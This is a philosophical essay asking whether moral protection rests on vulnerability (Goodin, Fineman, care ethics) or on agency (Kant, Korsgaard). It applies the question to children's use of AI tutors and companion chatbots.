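# Vulnerability or agency as the ground of moral protection, and what each asks of AI that shapes human development

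## What it means to ground moral protection

Nearly everyone accepts that adults owe children protection, and that people owe each other some protection throughout life. Moral philosophers disagree about why. Some ground this protection in vulnerability, because people can be harmed and depend on others to avoid it. Others ground it in agency, the capacity to choose and pursue a life of one's own. The disagreement matters for AI because children now use tutoring systems and companion chatbots while their abilities and attachments are still forming, and the two views may imply different duties for the companies that make these systems.

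A thirteen-year-old girl might ask a chatbot about algebra in the afternoon and tell the same chatbot about her day at night. Neither use is rare. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

One answer to why other people owe this girl protection is that they can hurt her. She may confide something and get a reckless reply, or come to rely on a companion that the company then withdraws. Another answer is that she is becoming someone who runs her own life, and other people can help or spoil that process. In practice the answers overlap a good deal, since most of what damages a child's growing independence also hurts her.

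The two answers are still different. Suppose the chatbot is always kind, writes her essays and settles every choice she brings to it, and she is content. Someone who would protect her because she can suffer harm has to identify a harm before objecting, and might count her lost independence as one. Someone who would protect her because she is learning to run her own life can object straight away. If she had an illness she would not survive into adulthood, her pain and fear would matter as much as before, but the adult she is becoming would provide much weaker grounds for protecting her.

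### Ground, moral status, agents and patients

A ground, in this debate, is the feature of a being or its situation that explains why others owe it protection. Usually the ground is meant to explain the being's moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, illustrates "for its own sake" by comparing a person with a painting. Destroying a beautiful painting for no reason may wrong its owner or other people with a claim on it, whereas injuring a person for no reason wrongs that person. The chapter therefore defines a being as having moral status when moral agents have obligations about how they treat it and have those obligations for its sake.

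Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, and philosophers usually assume that adult humans have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its core is a very strong presumption against interference such as killing someone, experimenting on them or directly causing them suffering. The presumption holds even when interference would benefit others, and if a catastrophe overrides it, there is still reason to regret the interference. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid the being and to treat it fairly. All beings with full moral status have it equally.

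That equality is a problem for both families of views because vulnerability and agency come in degrees. Philosophers who hold a threshold view reply that everyone with enough of the relevant feature has the same status, even if some have more of it. On a scalar view, status rises with the feature, which leads to results that are hard to accept. The more intelligent of two adults would have the stronger right not to be killed if intelligence were the ground, and the frailer of two people would matter more if it were vulnerability. People who call a child especially vulnerable usually mean that she needs more from others, or that others must take more care with her, not that she matters more.

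The philosopher Charles Taliaferro defines a moral agent as someone who can bring about events in praiseworthy or blameworthy ways, and a moral patient as someone whom others can morally mistreat (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moral patienthood*). On this usage, every moral agent is also a patient, but babies and some animals are only patients. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, allows one possible exception, a weak sense of moral agency that would include robots and corporations, which act but feel nothing. A thirteen-year-old is clearly a patient and already, to a considerable extent, an agent.

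### Who has a claim, what it covers and who must meet it

Arguments over vulnerability and agency often conflate three questions: who has a claim to protection, what others owe them, and which people or institutions owe it.

Knowing who is morally protected doesn't fully settle how they should be treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a seven-year-old typically counts as having full moral status, yet adults may treat her paternalistically in some respects, overriding or steering her choices for her own good. Her mother has equal status but different claims, because nobody could treat the mother that way on the same terms.

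Moral status also doesn't settle who has to act. The reasons it gives are impartial and apply to every moral agent. A parent has that impartial reason not to kill a child and a separate one that comes from being the parent. Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), which shaped much of the later debate, made the allocation of duties central. As *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) explains his view, a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats, and the more an agent can affect her interests, the greater that agent's responsibility to protect them. On this view, the company that runs the girl's chatbot acquires duties to her as she comes to depend on it, whether or not the company agreed to them.

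Several familiar objections address different questions. The objection that agency views leave out infants is about who has a claim. The worry that talk of vulnerability invites paternalism is about what others owe. Goodin objects to theories that trace duties to voluntary agreements, pointing out that people mostly don't choose their family duties. His objection is about who owes the duties. A philosopher could accept any one of these objections without accepting the others. A number of philosophers also answer one question by appeal to agency and another by appeal to vulnerability.

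### Vulnerability as a relation

A claim that someone is vulnerable is incomplete until it specifies the harm and its source. Formosa's *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* gives the full form: *x* is susceptible to *y* from *z*, where *y* is some harm, injury, failure or misuse. A person is vulnerable to assault by another person, a species to extinction through deforestation, an outdoor concert to cancellation because of rain. The *y* term has to be bad for *x*, so nobody is vulnerable to a pay rise. When people speak of the vulnerability of children in general, they leave the harms and their sources open because there are so many of both. In design, it helps to specify them. The girl is vulnerable to false beliefs from a chatbot's confident errors, and to grief from a company's decision to discontinue the character she talks to. Reducing one of these vulnerabilities may do nothing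 to reduce the other.

Formosa gives the example of a vase, which is vulnerable to breaking. Dropping a vase doesn't wrong it, so susceptibility to damage alone cannot ground moral status. A vulnerability-first view has to mean the vulnerability of beings for whom things can go well or badly. *Moral Status* makes the same restriction by requiring that a being have interests.

Some vulnerabilities are worth accepting because removing them would also remove something good. Formosa notes that anyone can become less vulnerable to disloyalty by having no friends, but would lose something very valuable. A game is only interesting if the players can lose. Similarly, the benefits of a child's schooling and friendships come with some exposure to failure and disappointment.

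Vulnerability has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body, has needs and lives among other people. In the narrow sense only people who are much more susceptible than others to a given harm are vulnerable. Each sense causes problems when used alone. If everyone is vulnerable, the concept does not help a school or a regulator decide whom to protect first, and it can encourage resignation about vulnerabilities that are unjust and removable. The narrow sense leads to lists of vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of American research ethics, singled out racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalized. Such lists include people who need no special protection, omit others who do, and can demean the people on them. Formosa combines both senses in one account, in which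 all people are vulnerable and some are much more so than others.

Recent work on chatbots assesses vulnerability by situation rather than by group. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to a combination of the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the pattern of the relationship and the features of the product. The same user can therefore be vulnerable in one conversation but not in the next. This account fits the thirteen-year-old better than a label based on her age would, since she may ask an algebra question at four o'clock and confess something at midnight. Her age is still one of several factors that matter.

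### Three sources of vulnerability

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds developed the most influential taxonomy of vulnerability, which classifies it by source. Inherent vulnerability comes from our bodies, our needs, our dependence on others, and our emotional and social natures. Hunger is a simple example. Everyone has this kind of vulnerability, but its extent varies with age, health and disability, and an infant has far more of it than a healthy adult.

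Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. Rogers and colleagues describe a family whose home floods. The family may be vulnerable for a few weeks in a rich country, with insurance and government help, but more or less permanently in a poor country with little support.

Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, injustice, or attempts to help that make things worse. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a person with a cognitive disability whose need for daily care exposes them to sexual abuse by a carer. Another example is the Australian federal government's intervention in remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which followed a 2007 report on child sexual abuse. Its stated aim was protection, but Rogers and colleagues argue that the policy equated vulnerability with lesser competence and so created new vulnerability in those communities. If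 a company offered a companion chatbot as a remedy for loneliness and it left lonely children with fewer friends, that would be another example.

The sources of vulnerability overlap. In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) treat pathogenic vulnerability as a subset of situational vulnerability, and they point out that even inherent features such as health depend heavily on social conditions. They also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is actual and requires action now. For example, all fertile women of childbearing age are dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on her health, income, where she lives and whether she can reach a hospital.

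### Agency, thin and demanding

Agency also has more than one sense, and who counts as an agent depends on which sense is used. In the thin sense, an agent is a being that can act for purposes. On the standard account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, this means acting intentionally, which normally means acting for a reason. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar exercises agency, because turning on the light was intentional even though alerting the burglar was not. A toddler who pulls over a chair to reach a biscuit is an agent in this sense, and on many views some animals are too.

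The demanding sense of agency involves reflection on one's own motives and on how to live. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring which of their desires move them. A girl who wants to keep chatting past midnight, but also wishes this desire did not move her so strongly, has what Frankfurt called a second-order desire. Michael Bratman puts more emphasis on agency over time. In his view, self-governing people have standing policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons, and those policies help make them the same agent from one year to the next. Moral philosophers who ground protection in agency generally need something close to this demanding sense, such as normative agency, the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life.

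A thirteen-year-old has full thin agency but has only partly developed the demanding kind. An agency-based case for protecting her therefore has to draw on both her present abilities and those she is still developing. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how developing abilities might count. A child has no right to vote, but adults may have reason to act as trustees of her future interests, and they would seem to wrong her if they never prepared her to vote. The claim that the same reasoning can support an infant's full moral status is much more contested.

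### AI that shapes development

Here, AI shapes development when it affects skills, attachments, beliefs or a sense of self that a person is still forming. A tutoring system does this when a pupil learns to write with it, and a companion chatbot may do it when a child learns from it what to expect of a friend. A spam filter normally would not. A product's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether it shapes development, since a thirteen-year-old's homework helper can also be her companion.

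Most of the relevant cases fall in childhood. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a paper on how child-safety experts assess chatbots, cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 12% in the Pew survey who had sought emotional support or advice, since someone can use a companion without ever confiding in it. The paper also gives a developmental reason for concern. Children are more likely than adults to judge information by surface cues such as how confident it sounds, and chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong.

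Development continues after eighteen, however. An adult who learns a language from an AI tutor is developing a skill, and a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may be forming an attachment and a new sense of who he is.

### Two families of views

"Vulnerability-first" and "agency-based" describe families of views rather than schools, and few philosophers would accept either as a complete theory. Some theorists, however, do set the two ideas against each other. The legal theorist Martha Fineman wants law and policy to start from a "vulnerable subject" and regards the independent, autonomous adult of liberal theory as a myth. O'Neill (1998), in *Vulnerability and finitude*, describes a wider body of work that uses vulnerability to challenge exaggerated pictures of human capacity and autonomy.

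Many others combine vulnerability and agency. Mackenzie and colleagues reject Fineman's opposition between the two and argue that responses to vulnerability should aim, wherever possible, to enable or restore people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to govern their lives by their own reasons. They favour relational accounts, on which people develop and keep that capacity only with the support of others. In *Vulnerability*, a review of their collection, Tronto reports Joel Anderson's view that autonomy and vulnerability to others are "entwined", because people need recognition from others to exercise their autonomy fully.

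The families still differ in their order of explanation, even among authors who use both ideas. Formosa begins with the dignity that human beings have through their capacity for rational agency. On this view, hunger, injury and dependence matter morally because rational capacities, and the bodies they need, are easily damaged. Martha Nussbaum, whose position Mackenzie and colleagues also discuss, begins with the human being as a mortal and needy animal. For Nussbaum, human dignity is the dignity of that sort of creature, and its reason is part of its animal life, growing and changing as the rest of it does.

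## The case for vulnerability and dependency as the ground

Vulnerability-first views get much of their support from the case of infants. A newborn has made no agreement with anyone, cannot return a favour and has no plans, yet hardly anyone doubts that the adults around it ought to look after it. The philosopher Hans Jonas built a theory of responsibility on this case in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). Jonas thought that anyone who looks at a newborn can see that they ought to take care of it. People can ignore this "ought", and some do, but in his view they cannot refute it. He modelled all other responsibility on a parent's responsibility for a child, in which the parent has power, the child could die without help, and only the parent owes a duty.

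Most people to whom an adult has duties, however, are less dependent than a newborn. A patient can usually find another doctor, and a friend can complain. Vulnerability seems the obvious source of our duties to an infant, but defenders of a vulnerability-first view have to show that it also explains these more ordinary duties.

### Goodin on promises and power

Most people accept that they owe more to their families, friends, clients and compatriots than to strangers. The traditional explanation, voluntarism, is that people take on these duties by making a promise or contract or accepting a role. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argues that the duties come instead from the other party's vulnerability. On this account, people have more duties than voluntarism implies, because their choices can help or harm many more people than they make commitments to.

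Voluntarism struggles to explain the duties even of parents who meant to have a child. Suppose a baby's parents agreed with each other that neither would feed it. Their agreement would not release them from the duty to feed the baby, because it would starve. Goodin argues more generally, in a passage from his book quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, that responsibilities to a dependent party "both precede and constrain any bargain" about rights and duties. He treats professionals in the same way. A surgeon whose patient has signed away every claim to careful treatment still has to operate carefully, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot protect himself.

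Goodin explains even promises by vulnerability, though they look like the best case for voluntarism. A woman whose friend promises to drive her to the airport does not book a taxi, so by the morning of the flight she depends on the friend. On this account, the friend chose to make the promise, but it binds because she would miss her flight if the friend broke it. The explanation works less well for a promise nobody relies on. If she had booked a taxi as a precaution, a friend who failed to turn up would still seem to have wronged her a little.

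Goodin concludes from such cases that people have a special responsibility to protect interests that are vulnerable to their actions and choices, in proportion to their power to affect those interests. The principle covers neglect as well as attack, whether the danger comes from people or from nature. A drowning man, for example, is vulnerable both to the water and to a bystander who has a rope and might not throw it.

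*The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin's book, uses the example of an airline passenger who suddenly stops breathing to show how responsibility follows power. The responsibility falls most heavily on the nurse, doctor or flight attendant who knows how to resuscitate him, while a philosopher without the training may have a good excuse for not stepping in. Goodin puts weight on "your special ability to help" as well as on the other person's need. It also matters how many others have that ability, since a passenger who depends almost entirely on a lone doctor would depend less on any one of three. Each doctor might then leave it to the others, so Goodin adds that when someone is vulnerable to a group, the group has a responsibility to organise itself so that somebody acts.

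That addition takes the argument from families to governments. No individual can support everyone who is ill or out of work, but a society can, and its members' choices determine whether such people go hungry. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin concludes that state welfare services are morally on a par with what people do for family and friends, and that people have similar duties to foreigners and future generations. This was the most contested step in the argument, and Obler and Goodin (1986) debated it in *Defending the Welfare State*, where the political scientist Jeffrey Obler disputed that responsibility for needy strangers has the same source as responsibility for relatives.

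Goodin thinks some dependent relationships are unacceptable even when the stronger party behaves well. As Mackenzie and colleagues read him, the opportunity for exploitation is greatest when one person needs a resource and can get it only from someone who has discretion over whether to provide it. In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin (1985) applies this argument to public benefits. What politicians call self-reliance usually means reliance on relatives, who necessarily have discretion over what they give, while an official who administers a legal entitlement need not have any. A retired woman who gets her rent from her son each month is therefore in a worse position than one who draws the same amount as a pension, even if the son has never missed a payment. The principle gives people a reason to change some relationships of dependence as well as to act decently within them.

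Goodin's account explains a wide range of duties with few assumptions, though vulnerability alone may not be enough to explain them. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* suggests that vulnerability explains why a class of people should receive protection, while something else explains why a particular agent has to provide it. A toddler's need shows that some adult must feed him. His parents have a stronger duty to do so than equally capable neighbours, but his dependence explains this only once custom or law has put him in his parents' charge. The account also has a more basic gap, because Goodin assumes that the vulnerable person's interests matter and works out only who must protect them. Some philosophers similarly argue that vulnerability creates no duties by itself and only draws attention to duties with another source.

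### Fineman's vulnerable subject

Goodin's principle concerns one party's exposure to another, while Martha Fineman's theory is about what law should assume about everybody. She came to it through the debate over divorce reform. *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (Fineman, 2017) recounts that American reformers in the late twentieth century treated husband and wife as equal partners. But many wives had cut back on paid work to raise children, and they usually kept raising them after a divorce, while the husband kept most of his salary. Fineman proposed giving the mother's household a larger share of the property. Equal-rights feminists and fathers' groups both condemned the idea as a violation of equality.

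Fineman responded by distinguishing two kinds of dependency. Inevitable dependency is the need for care that comes with infancy, with much illness and disability, and often with old age. Derivative dependency is the carer's own need for money and support while caring for someone. Critics replied that caring was a personal choice. In one version of this argument, if one person prefers a child and another prefers a Porsche, society has no reason to subsidise either. Fineman thinks this overlooks how much employers and governments need the workers and citizens whom families raise. In her view, carers, like soldiers, do a job for society and should get the resources to do it.

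Fineman (2008), in *The Vulnerable Subject*, broadened the argument from dependency to vulnerability, which she describes as universal, constant and inherent in the human condition. Fineman (2021), in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. Laws apply to everyone, so lawmakers need some picture of the ordinary person. In liberal law, this person is a competent, self-sufficient adult who makes contracts, gives consent and asserts rights. Nobody fits that description for their whole life. The law treats children, and sometimes elderly or disabled people, as special cases with a reduced legal status. Fineman argues that the independent adult can represent humanity only if we ignore all these exceptions. She replaces this adult with the "vulnerable subject", a person who, because they have a body, must live among other people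 and rely on institutions from birth to death.

Fineman defines vulnerability as openness to change in one's bodily or social well-being, including change for the better, and she counts the capacity to learn as an aspect of it. Formosa's definition covers only changes for the worse. Fineman's wider definition is useful for thinking about childhood, because the openness that allows children to grow and learn also exposes them to illness, neglect and bad teaching. But openness to improvement doesn't obviously call for protection, so the case for protecting people still depends on the changes that could make them worse off.

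If everyone is vulnerable, people cannot differ by being vulnerable or invulnerable. Fineman argues that they differ in resilience, which is the means and ability to recover from harm and setbacks, and to adapt and take advantage of opportunities. Nobody is born with it. People accumulate it through institutions that provide at least five kinds of resource:

- physical resources, such as housing, food, transport and savings
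- human resources, such as education, training and experience
- social resources, such as family, friends, political parties and unions
- ecological resources, which depend on a person's natural and built surroundings
- existential resources, such as religion, culture or art, which help people find meaning in their lives

Resilience and deficits both build up in sequence. A poor school leaves someone with fewer skills, which tends to mean worse jobs, more difficulty supporting a family and less money in old age. A gain in one institution can sometimes make up for a loss in another. Fineman's example is Head Start, the American federal pre-school programme for children from low-income families, which she thinks may predict a child's later school performance better than poverty does. On this account, when someone fails, we should first examine the institutions that should have supplied the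 missing resources.

The argument extends to the state because the state makes these institutions. Law gives marriage, custody, companies and pension funds their present form. Fineman, in *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, therefore rejects the usual choice between an active state and an inactive one. A government that leaves families or markets alone has already shaped them and is choosing to keep the current rules. A "responsive state" accepts this responsibility. It sets up and monitors institutions so that people can acquire resilience, and it has to explain any advantage it gives a group or tolerates. Fineman (2019), in *Vulnerability and Social Justice*, does not prescribe a form of government for this, so two countries could run their schools and clinics quite differently and both be responsive.

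Fineman's theory adds to the usual demand for equality by addressing relationships between people who aren't equals, such as parent and child. A claim of unequal treatment compares people who are supposed to be equals, which works well for votes and wages. But a parent and a small child aren't equals in strength, knowledge or authority, and the child would be worse off if the law treated them as equals. Fineman calls this inevitable inequality and also finds it between teacher and pupil, doctor and patient, and employer and employee. She says the law usually avoids the problem in two ways. It treats the employment contract as a bargain between equals, although employer and employee aren't equals, and it declares that equality doesn't apply to children, then tends to leave them to their families.

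Fineman thinks both responses let the state do too little. Where inequality is unavoidable, she would ask what justifies the stronger party's power, what limits it has and whether the surrounding institutions work well. A parent needs authority to put a child to bed or take her to the dentist, but the state is still responsible for the child too, and Fineman worries that strong parental rights often obscure that responsibility. She treats childhood as one stage in the life of the same vulnerable subject, so the state's responsibility should not shrink because the person is a child.

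For the same reason, Fineman objects to the phrase "vulnerable populations". During the coronavirus pandemic, official guidance singled out the elderly, then people with underlying conditions, then members of ethnic minorities. Fineman worried that people outside those categories would consider themselves safe and ignore the advice. Yet an elderly person did face a much higher risk of dying from the virus than a healthy twenty-year-old, and a hospital with few beds had to know that. Fineman accepts that particular groups suffer particular harms and need particular remedies, but she would describe these differences in terms of harm, disadvantage or missing resources, and apply "vulnerable" to everyone.

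Fineman's theory is mainly about what a government owes the people it governs. She starts from what makes a state legitimate and expressly avoids relying on the inherent worth or dignity of the individual. Her theory therefore explains well who must act, but less well why a being matters for its own sake. A child in another country is just as vulnerable as a child at home, but Fineman's argument is less clear about what anyone here owes her.

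### Care ethics from Gilligan to Tronto

Care ethics began in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral development by how closely their reasoning approached impartial principle. He derived his scale from studies of boys and men, and women tended to score lower on it. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Carol Gilligan argued that the scale missed another way of reasoning. She found that women deciding whether to have an abortion asked who would be hurt, who would be helped and which relationships would survive. Their reasoning also developed, from concern for themselves towards a recognition that self and others matter equally. Gilligan later reported that about half of women responded in this "voice" and that men rarely did. Critics have questioned her methods and results. Even if she was right about how people reason, it wouldn't follow that the reasoning is sound, since a woman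 with a violent husband may do well to leave him.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings bases a moral theory on the relation between a carer and the person cared for. The carer attends to the other person and tries to take in how things are for him, rather than imagining how she would feel in his place. Her energy then shifts towards his needs and projects. He must also receive the care and show that he has, as a baby does by smiling or settling, or a pupil by starting to pursue a question on his own. Noddings holds that without this response there is no caring relation, however hard the carer has tried. On this view, devoted teachers have not yet succeeded in caring if their pupils all feel that nobody cares about them.

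Noddings thinks that moral obligation grows out of ordinary affection. A mother usually wants to get up for her crying baby, without needing a principle. When she doesn't, she can draw on her memories of caring and being cared for, and on her wish to remain a caring person. This account explains why people feel bound to those near them much better than it explains obligations to people far away. In 1984 Noddings denied that she had an obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because the caring relation could not be completed without abandoning people she was already responsible for. She later gave more weight to concern for distant people, as a source of justice.

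The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay came to the subject partly through her daughter Sesha, who has severe intellectual disabilities and will always need care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she asks why women still lacked equality after the United States had removed most of the formal barriers. Her answer is dependency work, which means looking after people who can't look after themselves. Theories that treat society as an association of independent equals leave this work out. The political philosopher John Rawls, for example, assumed that citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". An infant doesn't fit that description, and a woman who gives up her earnings to look after one may no longer fit it either. Yet society could not continue if all women took up the lives that men have traditionally led and no men took over the caring. Kittay later found support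 in the work of the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, who argued that human infants survived only because mothers shared their care with others, and that people developed much of their trust and empathy through this sharing.

Kittay bases equality on the idea that everyone is "some mother's child". Every adult reached adulthood because somebody fed them, watched them and judged them worth caring for. The carer is also somebody's child, so if the person she looks after is worthy of care, she is too. On this argument, Sesha, her carer and a senator have equal standing, and none of them has to prove an ability first. Kittay has defended this position at length against the philosopher Jeff McMahan.

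The phrase has to mean that others ought to have cared for each person, not that they did, because some infants receive hardly any care and are no less worthy of it. That reading is plausible, but it makes actual care a sign of a person's worth, so something else must explain that worth.

The argument also changes what reciprocity means. A newborn can't return its mother's care, so someone else has to support her. Kittay models her principle of "doulia" on the doula, who cares for a mother after childbirth so that the mother can care for the baby. She wants public policy to follow this principle, so that people who care for dependants have a claim on the rest of society. In her view, a good carer puts her own needs aside long enough to see the other person's clearly, but doesn't give herself up altogether, because a relationship requires two people with needs and claims.

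Kittay (2020), in *The ethics of care*, observes that emphasizing choice leaves out many people whose cognitive impairments make choosing difficult. She adds that a movement that treats dependence as demeaning can make carers invisible, "creating one oppression in the effort to alleviate another". She concludes that an ethics built around the autonomous individual cannot serve as an ethics of inclusion unless an ethics of care corrects it.

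Virginia Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) answers the worry that much actual care is bad. For Held, care is both a practice and a value. The practice includes feeding, nursing, teaching and comforting, and it builds trust between the people involved. The value is the standard for judging the practice. Nursing home staff who wash and feed every resident on time, but roughly and without speaking to them, are practicing care and failing by its own standard. Held therefore isn't committed to approving of families as they are. She also treats persons as formed by relationships that they mostly did not choose, often with people who have more power than they do. In an earlier essay, she proposed replacing the contract with the bond between mother and child as a model for thinking about society.

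The political theorist Joan Tronto described care as a process that outsiders can inspect. *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides it into four phases and attaches a moral quality to each. Suppose a teacher notices that a boy comes to school hungry. This is "caring about", which takes attentiveness. The school decides that it must act, which is "taking care of" and requires responsibility. Kitchen staff then cook and serve a breakfast. This is "care-giving", and it requires competence because good intentions alone would not feed the boy. In the last phase, "care-receiving", he eats the breakfast or leaves it, perhaps because his religion forbids the food, and the adults must be responsive enough to notice. In a later book, Tronto added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which citizens arrange care to fit their commitments to justice and equality.

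Dividing care up in this way also shows that powerful people tend to decide that something should be done, while people with less money and status do the washing and feeding. *When Care and Violence Converge* quotes Tronto's claim that the distribution of caring work, and of care itself, helps keep patterns of subordination in place.

### A relationship or a shared condition

Fineman and the care ethicists both reject contract theory's picture of people as independent adults, and Fineman describes her own theory as a radical ethics of care for governments. But in care ethics the moral claim arises within a relationship between someone who needs a response and someone who can give it, while for Fineman it arises from a condition that every human being shares and is a claim on institutions.

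Suppose a four-year-old's parents have died and no relative will take her in. On Fineman's view, she has a full claim at once, even if nobody has met her, because she is human and lives under the state's authority. The case is harder for Noddings, since caring in her sense begins only when someone encounters the girl and responds. Kittay is closer to Fineman, because she thinks that a person in need has a claim on whoever is in a position to meet that need, and that society must support whoever does.

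Suppose the state places the girl in a clean, well-equipped home with twenty competent staff on a rota, none of whom stays for more than a month. She gets food, schooling and medical treatment. Most people would still think that something important was missing, and care ethics explains this directly, because no one in particular is attending to her. Fineman can say that stable attachments are a social resource and that a responsive state should fund foster families. That seems right, but the reason for it comes from what happens inside a good relationship.

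Fineman also objects that feminist care ethics deals with individual relationships and does not extend to a collective ethic for governments. This is a fair criticism of Noddings's position in 1984, but it's hard to apply to Kittay, who makes support for carers a public duty, or to Tronto, whose main subject is politics.

### Disagreements among the defenders

Goodin and Kittay both trace duties to dependence, and Kittay drew on Goodin's work. They disagree about whether it matters how the dependence arose. Goodin is broadly a consequentialist, someone who judges actions and rules by their results. He wants vulnerable people's interests protected, and he assigns responsibility to whoever can affect those interests most. Kittay objects that this ignores whether the relationship is just. If a family confiscates a migrant worker's passport and forces her to nurse their grandfather, he comes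 to depend on her more than on anyone else, so Goodin's principle seems to give her the strongest duty to stay. Kittay holds that coercion can cancel such an obligation.

A defender of Goodin could point out that the worker is also vulnerable, and far more vulnerable to the family than they are to her. Once her interests are counted, the best result would be for her to leave and for the family or the state to find another nurse. This reasoning may give the right verdict in most cases, but it weighs her interests against the grandfather's, and Kittay's point is that the family had no right to subject her interests to that weighing. The relational view seems better here, although it must also draw on justice, because looking only at the relationship between nurse and patient would miss the stolen passport.

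Margaret Urban Walker raises a related objection, which Susan Dodds develops in the collection by Mackenzie and colleagues. Walker distinguishes actual dependence on a particular person from the broader sense in which someone in need depends on anyone who could help. She argues that Goodin's convincing examples, such as parents and children, all involve actual dependence, and that social rules have already settled who must respond. Those rules also create vulnerability, because a society that gives parents the main responsibility for a child, and the authority to go with it, makes the child especially vulnerable to them. Dodds gives the example of a disturbed parent who keeps a child from all contact with other children or adults. The child becomes more dependent on the parent, and a simple reading of Goodin's principle would then assign that parent even more responsibility. Anyone who grounds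 moral protection in vulnerability therefore needs to ask who made a person dependent and whether the dependence should continue.

The defenders also disagree about what dependency is. Fineman sees it as the way vulnerability shows itself, and thinks everyone always depends on some institutions. Dodds uses the word more narrowly, for vulnerability that requires the support of one or more particular people. Everyone is vulnerable to ageing, but many eighty-year-olds depend on nobody for their daily care. A man who uses a wheelchair may depend on a helper in a city full of steps but on no one in a city with ramps and accessible buses. An infant depends on others physically, cognitively, emotionally, socially, legally and for the development of autonomy. The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to do, because it separates needs that a ramp or a pension can meet from those that only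 a person can meet.

Kittay is wary of turning this into a general preference for independence. No ramp, law or guarantee of equal opportunity will make Sesha self-supporting, and a theory that treats dependence as a problem to solve will treat her life as a failure. Kittay has also had to revise her own position, because wealthy countries increasingly rely on women who leave their own children, often for years, to look after other people's. A country could honour doulia among its citizens and still depend on foreign carers who cannot care for their own families. She now thinks that a public ethic of care confined to one state is incoherent, and that care needs global justice to support it.

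Mackenzie and colleagues want responses to vulnerability to support autonomy, and they think Goodin's duty of protection invites paternalism. This charge applies less to Fineman than her attacks on the "autonomous" adult suggest, because she also writes that a society must cultivate its members' autonomy by attending to their needs. Dodds agrees with Kittay that societies share caring work unfairly, and accepts that some people will never become autonomous. But she denies that respecting dependent people requires giving up autonomy as an ideal. She argues that in very many cases, one important aim of care is to help the dependent person become an agent.

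## The case for agency as the ground

Many people who ground protection in vulnerability still hope that care will help dependent people become agents. Agency theorists think others owe a person protection because she is an agent. In their view, the gravest wrongs override or bypass her ability to decide what is worth doing and act on her decision. Immanuel Kant, Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth try to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to a view like this. James Griffin's argument is less ambitious. He asks what the human rights tradition was meant to protect, and expects people to see why that matters once he has described it clearly.

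### Kant and Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Kant's Formula of Humanity, published in 1785, requires each person to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean our rational nature, particularly our capacity to choose our own ends. The formula allows people to use each other, as a passenger and a taxi driver do when one wants to get home and the other to earn a living. But a passenger who gets in knowing that she can't pay uses the driver merely as a means, because he accepted the trip believing that she would pay.

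In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard contrasts the formula with utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall. In principle, utilitarianism permits sacrificing one person to benefit others whenever that would do the most good, though utilitarians have offered many arguments that it would not really do so. For Kant, the sacrifice violates the victim's dignity, however much good comes of it.

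In 1986 Korsgaard proposed an explanation of why a capacity to choose should give anyone this dignity. Suppose a woman spends her evenings learning the cello. As a rational being, she can't decide to do this unless she thinks it worth doing. Yet nothing about cellos makes learning to play one good in itself, and if she had no interest in music she would have no reason to learn. She treats it as good because she has chosen it. Korsgaard argues that she thereby credits herself with the power to make her ends worth pursuing, and so values her own capacity for rational choice. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, discusses this as the "regress argument", since it works back from the goodness of an end to what that goodness depends on. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant argued this way. Even if he is right about Kant, Korsgaard's argument could still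 be sound.

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, reached the same conclusion from the idea of a practical identity, a description, such as "nurse" or "father", under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. A father who gets up at night for a sick child acts on a reason that comes from being a father, and so affirms the value of that role. But the role gives him reasons only because he can reflect on what it requires of him and adopt that as a rule for himself. So whenever he acts on a reason, he also affirms his value as a being who can govern himself by reasons.

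Critics have objected that something valuable can depend on a condition that isn't valuable itself. A gardener may need manure to grow good roses, for example, without admiring the manure. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that valuing a person, unlike admiring an object, consists largely in treating her choices and interests as things that matter. The cellist treats her own interest in music as a sufficient reason to practise, so she already values herself in the way that people value one another.

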